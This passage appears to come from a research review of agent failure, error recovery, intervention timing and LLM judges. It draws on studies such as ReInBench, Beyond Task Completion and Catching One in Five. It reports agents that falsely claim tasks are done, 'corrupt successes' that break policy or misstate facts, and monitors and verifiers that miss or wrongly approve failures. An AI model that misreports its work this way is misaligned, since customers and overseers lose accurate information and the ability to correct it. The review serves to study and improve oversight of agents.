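A more basic difficulty is that many failures have no single critical step. About two-thirds of the labels were on runs where no one step accounted for half of the total loss. The agent's chance of success fell gradually in these runs, so a judge that has to name one step will describe them poorly whichever step it picks.

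### When an error becomes irreversible

Even when a run has one critical step, nobody can be sure of it until the run ends. Zhao and colleagues studied this in 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, from seven models in three agent frameworks. They marked the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

| Point in the run | Median step |
|---|---|
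| Decisive error | 7 |
| No recovery after this point | 12 |
| First visible sign | 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

In one run, the agent tried to enter a code repository at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed that it had worked. By step 6 it had settled on building a website in the wrong folder. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when a command reported that the folder was not a repository.

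Within a single run, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was one step, shorter than the five-step difference between the medians in the table. In 39% of runs there was no gap, but in 239 runs, about a fifth, the error stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

Zhao and colleagues use "unrecoverable" to mean only that they did not see the agent recover. The same error could be critical in one attempt and harmless in another, depending on what the agent does afterwards. A judge that has read the run only up to step 8 therefore has to predict whether the agent will recover.

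In a test of this, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening parts of 600 runs and judged whether each had already passed the point of no recovery. It was right in 82% of the cases it flagged, but it missed most of the runs that had passed that point. Given only the task's name, it caught 18% of them, and adding the requirements raised this to 29%. It flagged at most 8.7% of failures before they became irreversible. The agents in the study used 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so current agents may fail at different points.

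Continuing a run repeatedly from a given step gives a less arbitrary answer. Shen and colleagues define the point of no return as the earliest step from which the agent's chance of success stays below 15%, allowing for statistical error. They also calculated when restarting would be better than continuing. Restarting at that moment raised expected success from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a judge had named lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points.

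This method requires a system that can return to an earlier state. An operator cannot, for example, take back a real payment to see what the agent would have done next. The researchers could reproduce only 74% of the runs they tried, because some programs gave different output each time.

### The case for counting every error

Calling an error recovered assumes that the fix was complete and that it lasted. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested both assumptions on 129 errors that agents had made in simulated environments, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line. The researchers restored the system to the moment after each error and had twelve models continue from there, with varying amounts of help. They scored separately whether the model corrected the error, whether the correction lasted, whether other data stayed intact and whether the task succeeded.

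Fixes did not always last. The table shows what happened when the models received a repair plan.

| Environment | Runs that corrected the error | Runs that later undid the correction |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL (scripted requests to applications) | 84 | 13 |
| τ²-bench (phone and bank customers) | 58 | 4 |
| AppWorld (personal apps) | 26 | 1 |

Overall, 11% of the corrections were later undone. The rate was the same in a separate test in which the researchers' software made the correction and handed the run back to the model. The model undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs.

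Some fixes caused new damage or left the job unfinished. In four of the 25 AppWorld runs where the correction was still in place at the end, the agent had damaged data it should have left alone. In τ²-bench, 54 runs ended with the error corrected, but only 17 met all the requirements for a complete recovery, which included finishing the customer's request, following the policy and telling the customer about the mistake. Without a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the mistake in 74% of its runs, and no other model did so in more than 6%.

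Other errors cannot be fixed at all. The researchers proved from the environments' code that no available action could correct 15 of the 129 errors. In a separate set of runs, they tried to establish exactly when correction became impossible. They succeeded in nine cases, and in each one the erroneous action itself made correction impossible.

These rates probably overstate how often fixes go wrong in ordinary use, because Dokme and colleagues chose errors that still needed repair and most models had to continue from another model's work.

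The study also shows a limit of the term "critical failure", which by definition applies only to failed runs. In AppWorld, 84 of the continued runs passed the task's tests, but 40 of those 84 still contained the original error, including some with a duplicate payment. These 40 runs counted as successes even though the agent had not recovered, so an annotator who looks only for critical failures would never examine them.

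### Successes that break the rules

A run can also reach the right end state in the wrong way, which Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call a corrupt success in *Beyond Task Completion*. Advani (2026) describes the opposite case, false success, in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*: the agent says the task is done but the end state is wrong. A test of the end state catches a false success but not a corrupt one.

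Cao and colleagues, who work at the travel technology company Amadeus, looked for corrupt successes in simulated retail and airline customer service. A GPT-5 judge read each run and answered six yes-or-no questions:

- Did the agent's actions follow the policy?
- Did it describe the policy correctly?
- Did it do what it said it had done?
- Did it report data accurately?
- Did it respect the customer's wishes?
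- Did it answer the customer's questions?

The stricter score multiplies the benchmark's own result by the six answers, each 0 or 1, so a single "no" turns a success into a failure.

| Model and domain | Ordinary success rate | Stricter success rate | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
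| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The definition changes which model looks better. In retail, Mistral beats Kimi on the ordinary score but loses to it on the stricter one. GPT-5 completed 58% of retail tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% when every attempt also had to pass the six checks.

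The researchers read all 131 runs in the airline domain that the judge had flagged as corrupt successes, and confirmed 94% to 95% of them, depending on the model. One of the few false alarms arose because the judge treated "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different things. The check doesn't show how many violations the judge missed, because the researchers read only flagged runs.

A figure as high as 78% needs some interpretation, because an agent that describes a fare rule wrongly gets the same zero as one that makes a forbidden refund. In the airline domain, actions that broke the policy made up 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the model. Many of the rest were false statements about the policy or the customer's data, which matter to a customer who relies on them. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the score treats these violations alike and suggest weighting them by risk.

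The checks also apply to every step, so under a literal reading, an agent that quotes the wrong price fails even if it corrects the price in its next message.

Counting every error also requires agreement on what an error is, which is hard to reach even for successful runs. Shen and colleagues gave their judges ten successful runs by one agent, and the two newest models each reported a mistake in eight of them. A human annotator working from the same instructions flagged one of the ten, and another model that worked in the same way as the human flagged none. The two newest models may have found real errors, since most successful coding runs in the study by Zhao and colleagues contained an error that the agent fixed, or they may have objected to steps that were merely unusual. Telling which explanation is right would require a careful list of the errors in each run.

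### Which definition suits which purpose

For debugging, it makes sense to start with unrecovered errors. Qi and colleagues used a program to find the critical error in each failed run and turn it into advice for a second attempt, which improved success by an average of 10.8%. The program also checks whether each error had a lasting effect, rather than strictly dividing errors into fixed and unfixed.

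| | No lasting effect | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent fixed the error | Clean resolution | Costly resolution |
| Agent did not fix it | Latent error | Active error with visible consequences |

A resolution is costly if it used more than half of the run. The agent may then have too few steps left to finish, so the program keeps the error as a possible cause of the failure. Operators who pay for every step may want to count costly resolutions even in successful runs.

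The end state is enough to score outcomes, as long as the test covers all of it. A test that checks whether a friend received the money, but not whether the agent paid only once, will pass some of the runs that Dokme and colleagues found.

Compliance audits have to count errors the agent later fixed, at least when the rules cover the agent's actions and not only the final result. If an agent opens a customer's record without checking who is asking, closing the record doesn't undo the disclosure. An auditor has little reason to count a mistyped search that the agent corrected, because it breaks no such rule.

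Training is the hardest case. A reward that depends only on the end state teaches the agent that corrupt successes are acceptable, but a reward that drops to zero after any violation gives it no reason to correct a mistake. The step-by-step losses that Shen and colleagues measure do give it a reason, since a step that repairs damage earns credit. They would still reward corrupt successes unless the definition of success included the rules, and running hundreds of continuations per run would take a lot of compute.

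Less exact labels can still help an agent improve. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to a system that turns past runs into written instructions for later tasks. Accuracy on those tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the same system ran without the diagnoses.

An organisation with several of these purposes can annotate its runs just once. Barke and colleagues record every error in order and mark the critical one, so the same labels can give a false-alarm rate under either definition. But their dataset contains only failed runs, so someone would have to annotate successful runs in the same way to measure false alarms.

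## Waiting for an agent to recover before raising an alarm

While an agent is running, no one can know which errors it will undo, so a monitor that interrupts at every error will interrupt many agents that were about to correct themselves. Duan and colleagues therefore argue that a monitor should let the agent continue when recovery is likely and intervene mainly on errors that will probably last. Monitors usually intervene by sending the agent a message, such as a warning or a suggested correction.

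The agent may already have fixed the error by the time a correction takes effect, and fixing one error may help the agent deal with the next.

### How often and how quickly agents recover

The evidence comes from ReInBench, an October 2026 dataset built on recorded runs from two public collections, OSWorld-Verified and Online-Mind2Web. In the OSWorld-Verified runs, agents browse the web, edit documents and spreadsheets, and move between applications on a desktop computer. In the Online-Mind2Web runs, an agent works only on websites.

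Two language models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, independently marked the errors in each run. Three researchers then checked every annotation and, when the models disagreed, went through the whole run again together. For each error, they recorded the step where it began, the step where the agent visibly noticed it (if any), and the step by which the agent had removed its effect. They also recorded what visible state would prove the recovery. The researchers could see the models' labels while checking, which may have influenced their own.

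| Agent's model | Tasks | Runs | Errors | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 304 | 588 | 268 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 339 | 343 | 226 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 343 | 271 | 165 | 60.9% |
| All three | Desktop | 986 | 1,202 | 659 | 54.8% |
| GPT-5 | Web | 273 | 201 | 66 | 32.8% |
| Total | | 1,259 | 1,403 | 725 | 51.7% |

Different tasks don't explain the gap between the two Claude models. On tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%. The web figure is harder to compare because both the model and the agent software differed, and the records had no screenshots to confirm a recovery.

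Agents that recovered took a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. A few took far longer, up to 78 steps on the desktop and 48 on the web.

Agents also completed the task more often when they recovered from every error, but not when they recovered from only some. Among the 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs with full recovery, 18.0% with partial recovery, and 20.6% with no recovery.

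The evidence that agents learn from recovering is weaker. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run, but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agent reuses what worked before. The gap could also arise because some types of error are easy to fix whenever they occur.

### A rule for when to interrupt

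Suppose a monitor has found an error, and let *p* be the chance that it will last, meaning that the agent never undoes it. Let *a* be the cost of interrupting an agent that would have recovered, and *b* the cost of leaving a lasting error alone. If an interruption always repairs a lasting error, interrupting costs (1 − *p*)*a* on average and staying silent costs *pb*. Interrupting is cheaper when

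*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

On the desktop tasks in ReInBench, 45.2% of errors lasted. If *a* and *b* are equal, the threshold for interrupting is 50%, so a monitor with no other information about the error should not interrupt. If a lasting error is twice as bad as a needless interruption (*b* = 2*a*), the threshold drops to 33% and the monitor should interrupt. Interrupting and not interrupting are equally good when *b* is about 1.2 times *a*.

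The break-even point depends heavily on the agent. It is 0.8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so if a false alarm does as much harm as a missed error, the monitor should interrupt the older model but not the newer one. These are illustrations, since nobody has measured *a* and *b* on these tasks.

### What a two-step wait reveals

The monitor can also wait before raising an alarm. The median recovery on desktop tasks took two steps, so after two steps about half of the temporary errors have cleared, while all the lasting ones remain.

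| When the monitor decides | Errors still open | Lasting | Would recover | Share lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 1,202 | 543 | 659 | 45% |
| After two steps | about 873 | 543 | about 330 | 62% |

If a false alarm and a missed error are equally bad, a monitor that should have stayed silent at the start should now interrupt, because the agent has had time to recover and hasn't. Retrying a failed tool call is another way to gather more evidence before raising an alarm. Cumulative-sum alarms do this too, by adding up weak signs of trouble over several steps.

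A lasting error can do more damage during the wait. Let *c* be that extra damage per error. Compared with interrupting at once, the two-step wait avoids half of the needless interruptions but adds *c* for every lasting error. With the desktop figures, waiting is better if *c* is less than about 0.6*a*. This is also an illustration, and it assumes that the monitor catches every error and can tell which ones are still open, which real monitors often can't.

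### Predicting recovery when the error occurs

A monitor could avoid the wait if it could predict which errors will last. Duan and colleagues built a program called ReCoF to make this prediction. Its input is the task and up to five steps of the run, ending with the erroneous one. The steps include the agent's reasoning, its actions, the responses and any screenshots.

ReCoF includes a set of small classifiers called Recovery Pattern Experts. Pretrained models convert the text and screenshots into numbers, and the classifiers learn from past errors which patterns tended to come before a recovery. These patterns include signs such as repeated actions and changes in the screen and the agent's reasoning over the last few steps. Each classifier then scores how likely the current error is to last, from 0 to 1.

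The other part, Conditional Decision Fusion, uses a language model (GLM-5.3-Flash) to predict whether the agent will recover. A logistic regression then combines this prediction with the classifiers' scores and the identity of the agent's model. The prediction also changes each classifier's weight, so the same score can count for more when the prediction agrees with it. If *v* is +1 for a predicted lasting error and −1 for a predicted recovery, classifier *j* has the weight *wⱼ* + *v uⱼ*, where the regression learns both *wⱼ* and *uⱼ*.

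The researchers tested ReCoF on 238 desktop errors from held-out tasks. They compared it with a direct prompt to the same language model and with four existing monitors adapted to predict recovery. The monitors were Wink, AgentForesight (which looks for decisive errors), PrefixGuard (which estimates the risk of failure) and *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which gives agents lessons from earlier recoveries. Precision and recall in the table refer to lasting errors.

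| Method | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: precision / recall | Claude Sonnet 4.5: precision / recall | Kimi K2.5: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoF | 69.6% / 74.7% | 72.2% / 64.4% | 71.1% / 58.9% |
| Direct prompt | 69.8% / 56.6% | 72.2% / 56.5% | 50.0% / 44.4% |
| Wink | 65.9% / 54.7% | 66.7% / 43.5% | 20.0% / 16.7% |
| Sentry | 69.0% / 37.7% | 72.2% / 56.5% | 42.9% / 16.7% |
| AgentForesight | 78.3% / 34.0% | 76.9% / 43.5% | 40.0% / 11.1% |
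| PrefixGuard | 53.0% / 68.3% | 41.2% / 15.7% | 42.9% / 50.0% |

ReCoF found more lasting errors than the direct prompt for all three agents. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, part of that gain came from flagging more readily, as ReCoF wrongly flagged 27% of recoverable errors, compared with 19% for the direct prompt. For Kimi K2.5, ReCoF also raised fewer false alarms. But the test set had only 23 lasting errors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 18 for Kimi K2.5, so ReCoF caught only about two and three more errors, respectively.

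Across all three agents, about 69% of ReCoF's "will last" predictions were right, and it caught about 69% of the lasting errors. A monitor could instead wait two steps before raising an alarm. If half of the recoverable errors in this test set also cleared in that time, 57% of the errors still open would be lasting ones, and the monitor would have missed no lasting errors. An operator could combine the two methods by interrupting at once when ReCoF predicts a lasting error, and after two steps for any other error still open.

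The researchers gave ReCoF the step that contained the error. A live monitor has to find that step itself, so its misses and false alarms would add to ReCoF's.

### What happened when monitors intervened

ReInBench shows which errors were resolved without help, but Duan and colleagues did not test any interventions. Their data therefore can't show whether a warning would have helped with the lasting errors or disrupted some of the recoveries.

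Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured both effects by running agents on the same tasks with and without a critic, a small model that predicts failure and interrupts. Let *p* now be the share of whole runs that fail without help, *r* the share of those that the critic rescues, and *d* the share of successful runs that it spoils. Intervention raises the success rate when

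*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

This has the same form as the earlier rule, but uses measured rates instead of assumed costs. In one set of 100 questions that required several steps of research, an agent based on Qwen-3-8B failed 42 without help. Intervention by the critic turned 7 of those failures into successes, but also turned 11 of the 58 successes into failures. At those rates, intervention helps only if the agent fails more than about 53% of the time. This agent failed 42% of the time, so its success rate fell by four percentage points. On simulated household tasks, a pilot estimated a failure rate of 89% and a threshold of 82%. Intervention helped slightly in the full test, where the best setting raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

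The losses occurred even though the critic was accurate, with an AUROC of 0.94. Another agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% to below 39% on the research questions. Repeated interruptions often used up its steps, and the share of runs that ended without an answer rose from 3% to 46%.

The timing results partly support waiting. On the research questions, every run that would have succeeded but failed after an interruption was interrupted in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. The Qwen agent succeeded 53% of the time when the critic could interrupt only after step 5, compared with 51% at the critic's usual setting and 57% without a critic. On the household tasks, however, allowing only late interruptions removed the critic's benefit, with success rates between 4.3% and 5.8%, no better than without a critic. When most runs are going to fail, delaying interruptions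 can prevent more rescues than disruptions.

Sentry's results are more favourable to intervention. Ji and colleagues took 200 points at which Sentry had detected a problem, such as a loop or unsupported reasoning, and continued the run from each one with and without guidance. The agent recovered within ten steps in 67 cases without guidance and in 121 with it.

| | Recovered with guidance | Did not recover with guidance |
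|---|---|---|
| Recovered unaided | 55 | 12 |
| Did not recover unaided | 66 | 67 |

Guidance rescued half of the cases that would have stayed unresolved and spoiled 18% of those that would have recovered. If a rescue and a spoiled recovery matter equally, intervening does more good than harm when more than about 27% of errors wouldn't recover unaided. Here 67% didn't, so intervening was clearly right. Guidance also improved the final score in 74 cases and lowered it in 25. The agent's output is partly random, so two unaided continuations would sometimes have differed too, and both the rescue and spoiling rates include some of that noise. The agent was a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and stronger agents may need less help.

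In the same study, helping the agent without first checking whether it needed help was worse than not helping at all. The agent's average reward on a shopping benchmark was 0.468 with the check, 0.136 when the researchers removed the check, and 0.170 when the agent got no help.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the effect of waiting itself in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*. They gave an agent in a simulated household an outdated description of its surroundings, then split the run into two branches. In one, the software checked the surroundings again and showed the agent their current state, either immediately or after one, two or four more actions. In the other, the agent continued without this refresh.

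On 93 tasks that the agent normally solved, an immediate refresh raised success by 7.5 percentage points, and a refresh one action later raised it by 11.8. The sample is too small to show that waiting was better, and even the effect of the immediate refresh could be due to chance. When the agent's information was already correct, an immediate refresh lowered success by 6.5 points, so a needless interruption does harm even if it only repeats correct information.

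Xiao and colleagues then trained a program to refresh only when the predicted benefit was large enough. Over 300 new runs, it raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%, rescuing 11 runs and spoiling 2. It never interrupted a run in which the agent had correct information. But the researchers had planted these errors, and refreshing is a much simpler remedy than advising an agent about a bad plan.

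An LLM judge that is allowed to wait may still raise an alarm too early. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had language models act as teachers while a student model worked through a problem. The teachers read the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time, and after each piece they could wait or step in. They stepped in on 90% of problems, on average after seeing only 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone.

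When the teachers saw the complete reasoning and knew whether the answer was right, they interrupted fewer than 3% of the students who would have succeeded. Instructions to intervene only when necessary made little difference. Tutoring differs from monitoring an agent, but these results suggest that the software around the judge should enforce the wait, for example with a minimum number of steps.

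### Errors that stay hidden

The short recovery times in ReInBench describe only the errors that agents fixed. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied errors that desktop agents had not fixed. They located the critical failure in each of 619 failed runs by six agents. They then restored the computer to its state 0 to 25 steps after that failure and had the same agent continue, with its earlier history but no warning.

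The agents seldom noticed that anything was wrong. The highest rate of noticing for any agent at any starting point was 44.0%, by Claude Opus 4.8, and most rates were below 30%. GPT 5.5 had the highest rate of finishing the task in at least one of three attempts, at 25.5%. Agents completed the task only slightly more often when they noticed the error (15.6% of runs) than when they didn't (12.2%). When they noticed it but still failed, it was often because they left the damaged file or record as it was.

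These errors also took a long time to show, with a median of 17 steps between the critical failure and the first clear evidence of it. In 60% of the cases where evidence appeared, it appeared only at the final step. Waiting two steps would not have revealed most of these errors.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Hu and colleagues selected errors that lasted. Together, the results favour a short wait over a long one. An agent that fixes an error usually does so within a few steps. After that, it may lose access to the evidence. Between 20 and 25 steps after the error, when the screenshot of it dropped out of the agents' history, GPT 5.5 noticed errors more often (21.0%, up from 16.2%) but completed fewer tasks (18.9%, down from 25.5%).

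Agents can also finish a task without dealing with an error properly. In *ParaRecover*, Guan, Yin and Shen (2026) gave models partly completed plans containing one or more of 14 types of error, such as a missing dependency, a wrong parameter or a redundant tool call. The models had to explain what had gone wrong and write a new plan. In easier cases the error came from the latest round, and in harder ones it had spread over several rounds.

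Between 88% and 95% of the tasks still succeeded, but no model scored above 59 out of 100 for replanning quality, which covers unnecessary changes and wasted rounds. Every model found errors harder to handle once they had spread. GPT-4o mini's average score fell from 42 to 37, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell only from 69 to 67.

Guan and colleagues broke down two models' results by error type. Both models had the most trouble diagnosing redundant calls, because these cause no visible failure. A monitor that waits for the agent to detect a redundant call could wait until the run ends, although the only harm may be a higher bill.

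Success rates were higher in ParaRecover than on desktop tasks, perhaps because its tools were simulated and a model could replace a bad plan in the next round. On a real desktop, a mistake ends up in files and databases that later steps rely on.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Waiting is hardest to defend when an error can't be reversed. If leaving an error alone would be 99 times as bad as a needless interruption, the rule gives a threshold of 1%, so the monitor should interrupt on slight suspicion. But the rule only works if an interruption can still repair the damage. Once an agent has sent a payment to the wrong person or deleted the only copy of a file, a warning comes too late, so the monitor has to act before such a step.

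*AgentTether* (2026) describes a monitor that treats such steps differently. It responds to direct evidence, such as an unexpected destructive action. It also checks whether the agent has made the required corrections before any step that resembles a submission. When it intervenes, it uses the least disruptive response available. An operator could use such a check for payments, deletions and outgoing messages, and still let the agent recover by itself from a mistyped search.

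### An experiment that would compare the two policies

None of the existing studies varied the delay before intervening on natural errors. Duan and colleagues observed natural errors without intervening, Ji and colleagues intervened but did not vary the delay, and Xiao and colleagues varied the delay but planted the errors.

A better test would start from errors that agents make by themselves in systems that researchers can restore to an earlier state. Each time a monitor flags an error, the researchers would continue the run several times under each of four policies:

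- never intervene
- intervene at once
- intervene after two steps if the error is still open
- intervene at once only if a predictor such as ReCoF expects the error to last

The monitor would have to find the errors itself, so that its false alarms on sound runs count against every policy that uses it. The researchers would record whether the task succeeded, what lasting damage the agent did and how many extra steps it took. They would report reversible and irreversible actions separately.

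The experiment would have to be large. If one policy completed 30% of tasks and another 35%, a simple comparison would need about 1,400 runs per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Continuing several times from the same state would reduce that number. The experiment would also need current agents, because the recovery rate differed by 20 points between two Claude models in ReInBench. That difference is enough to reverse the decision about whether to wait when a false alarm and a missed error are equally harmful.

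## What LLM judges miss in agent runs, and why

A monitor must find an error before it can choose whether to wait or interrupt. LLM judges often miss errors, though the rate varies widely between studies. The judge with the best precision in a 2025 comparison passed about an eighth of failed web runs, while judges on teams of coding agents approved half of the failing work. Judges miss errors partly because of how the models read a run, and partly because of what the people who set up the judge let it see and record.

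### Judges of web agents

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 judges on runs by web agents. The agents used four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their tasks ranged from online shopping to scheduling in office software. Six experts reviewed the 1,302 runs and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, caused unwanted side effects or got stuck repeating actions. When two experts labelled the same runs, they agreed on whether the agent had succeeded 89.3% of the time.

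The most precise judge on the 1,106 test runs was a GPT-4o judge that read a text outline of the final page. Its precision on success was 69.8%, so about 30% of the runs it passed had failed.

This judge missed much less than 30% of the failures, because most of the runs were failures. The published percentages imply the following counts.

| Tasks | Failed runs | Missed errors | Successful runs | False alarms |
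|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (everyday sites) | 191 | 45 (24%) | 119 | 13 (11%) |
| VisualWebArena (tasks that need images) | 197 | 40 (20%) | 79 | 11 (14%) |
| WorkArena++ (office software) | 296 | 17 (6%) | 52 | 23 (44%) |
| The other two sets | 127 | 4 (3%) | 45 | 3 (7%) |
| All | 811 | 106 (13%) | 295 | 50 (17%) |

Overall, the judge was slightly more likely to reject a good run than to pass a bad one. It was lenient on everyday sites and strict on office software, so its miss rate on one kind of task is a poor guide to its miss rate on another. Across all 12 judges, miss rates calculated the same way range from 12% to 27%.

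The benchmarks' own rule-based graders showed the opposite pattern, passing only 4% of failed runs but rejecting 44% of successful ones. In one WebArena task, the user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepts only the exact text "Acadia National Park", so an agent that gives the same answer in a full sentence fails. Such rules can also misrank agents. On WebArena, they scored a Qwen2.5-VL agent above a GPT-4o agent, although the experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded more often.

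All the judges in this comparison used models from early 2025 or before, so their error rates are weak evidence of how current judges perform. Rosset and colleagues' 2026 Universal Verifier missed far fewer failures, but it was tested on different tasks.

### Verifiers that approve failing work

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found much more leniency among judges that work as part of a team. In its set-up, a planner reads the full requirements, an executor does the work from a short brief and the planner's messages, and a verifier decides whether the result is acceptable. The verifier can read the requirements, the files and the executor's test logs, but it cannot run anything. Its instructions are to approve the work only if it meets every requirement. A fixed script then grades the result.

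The researchers tried every assignment of three models to the three roles, for 2,025 runs. Of these, 1,083 had both a verdict and a grade.

| Verifier | Failing work approved | Sound work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140 of 233 (60%) | 0 of 98 (0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87 of 113 (77%) | 16 of 86 (19%) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 157 of 432 (36%) | 4 of 121 (3%) |
| All | 384 of 778 (49.4%) | 20 of 305 (6.6%) |

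The total combines two different problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 never rejected sound work, so it could have been stricter without raising many false alarms. Gemini 3 Flash rejected 23% of failing work and 19% of sound work, so it barely distinguished the two, and a stricter threshold wouldn't fix that.

The 49.4% figure depends on how the 942 runs without a usable verdict are counted. If all 942 were failing runs and counted as rejections, the rate would drop to 22.3%. The graders may also have been wrong on some tasks. On the tasks that passed the researchers' audit, verifiers approved 38.7% of failing work. All three verifiers were small, cheap models, and a larger model that could run the tests itself might do much better.

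People in the verifier's role weren't obviously stricter. In 11 sessions with all-human teams, the verifier approved every submission, but none passed all the checks when the researchers graded them later. The researchers could not fully reproduce one of the tests in their grading, so some approvals may have been right.

### Credit for work that never happened

Judges sometimes give credit for work when the record contains no sign of it. In *OmniStepBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 42 models on 233 tasks and used Qwen3.5-VL-Plus to score 4,096 of the runs, either alone or together with fixed checks. They then used simple rules, such as whether the agent had called a tool or written a file, to pick out 182 positive scores with little evidence for them. Claude Opus 4.6 read the full record of each of these runs and found that 143 of the scores had no support.

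| What happened in the run | Unsupported scores |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated itself until it ran out of context | 86 |
| The judge mistook the reference answer in its own instructions for the agent's answer | 26 |
| The agent wrote text that looked like a tool call, but nothing ran | 20 |
| The agent's output was incomplete or malformed | 7 |
| The agent ran out of time | 4 |

In one run, the agent had to name the disease that killed an author and save the answer in a file. It put the right answer inside text that looked like a command to write the file, but no file existed. The judge gave full credit. In another run, the agent said a table contained no anomalies. The judge's instructions listed the table's two anomalies, and the judge credited the agent with finding both.

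The 143 scores are 3.5% of the runs the judge scored. This percentage is not a miss rate, because those runs include successes and the rules could find only failures that left an unusual record. An independent check suggests the judge made other errors too. When experts scored 100 of the runs, their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the unsupported scores halved the difference to 0.049.

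Most of the cases came from weak agents. Models that the researchers ran on their own hardware, with a 32,000-token context limit, accounted for 124 of the 143 cases and all the loops and imitation tool calls. A judge that works well on one set of agents may therefore do worse on another that fails in stranger ways.

### When the agent says the task is done

False successes, where the agent claims to have finished but the end state is wrong, are harder for LLM judges to catch because the record looks much like that of a good run. Advani examined 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, which simulates customer-service tasks and checks the final state of the database. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 36% were false successes. In another 44%, the agent admitted that it could not finish, asked whether to proceed or passed the customer to a person. The rest were unclear.

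False successes made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can also check and change the state of the system. The customer's access may discourage false claims, but telecom tasks differ from the others in many other ways. The rate also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to explain in its reasoning why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

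On AppWorld, the figure was 76%. It covers only older models and failed runs in which the agent explicitly reported success or failure. Advani also left out two agent designs that always report success, so the 76% isn't an estimate for AppWorld as a whole.

A program assigned the tau2-bench labels by matching phrases in the agent's last message. It counted "successfully" and "has been" as claims of success, and "I cannot" and "I'm sorry" as admissions of failure. A person who read 200 of the runs agreed with the program on 91.5% of them. But the method doesn't check whether the agent's claim was false. If an agent forgot to change one order but correctly said it had cancelled another, the run would still count as a false success.

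Advani then used five different prompts to ask five models to distinguish about 95 false successes from about 105 real ones. Three of the models also received the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken. The table gives the AUROC for each version.

| Version | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
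| Last message removed | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Tool calls and results only | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| Full specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | | |

No combination exceeded 0.65, and most were close to chance. With about 200 runs, the margin of error on the best result is roughly 0.08, so the true value could be up to 0.72. That would still be poor for a judge given the actions the agent should have taken. Small classifiers trained on the text of past runs did considerably better, which suggests the records contained usable evidence. However, none of the five judges is a 2026 model, and nobody has repeated the test with current ones.

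### An ordering agent whose gate stopped nothing

The lowest recall comes from a working product. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that their company, Lumivate, built to take food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Customers write in English or Mandarin. The agent searches the menu, fills the cart, answers questions and places the order once the customer confirms it.

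A program generated test conversations with five to nine customer messages each, and an LLM judge scored every one. An analyst then read the full conversations and tool calls, and recorded a problem as a pattern only if it recurred, for example with different kinds of customer or in both languages.

In the first batch, the analyst found nine patterns and the automated system had captured two of them, a recall of 22%. With only nine patterns, the true figure could be anywhere from 6% to 55%. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, the review confirmed 23 separate defects, but the automated gate marked none of the conversations as failed, so the upper limit on its recall there is about 14%.

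These are not two independent measurements of the same thing. The numbering suggests that the 100 conversations include the first batch. The gate failed none of the 100, so the two captured patterns probably came from a separate log of low scores.

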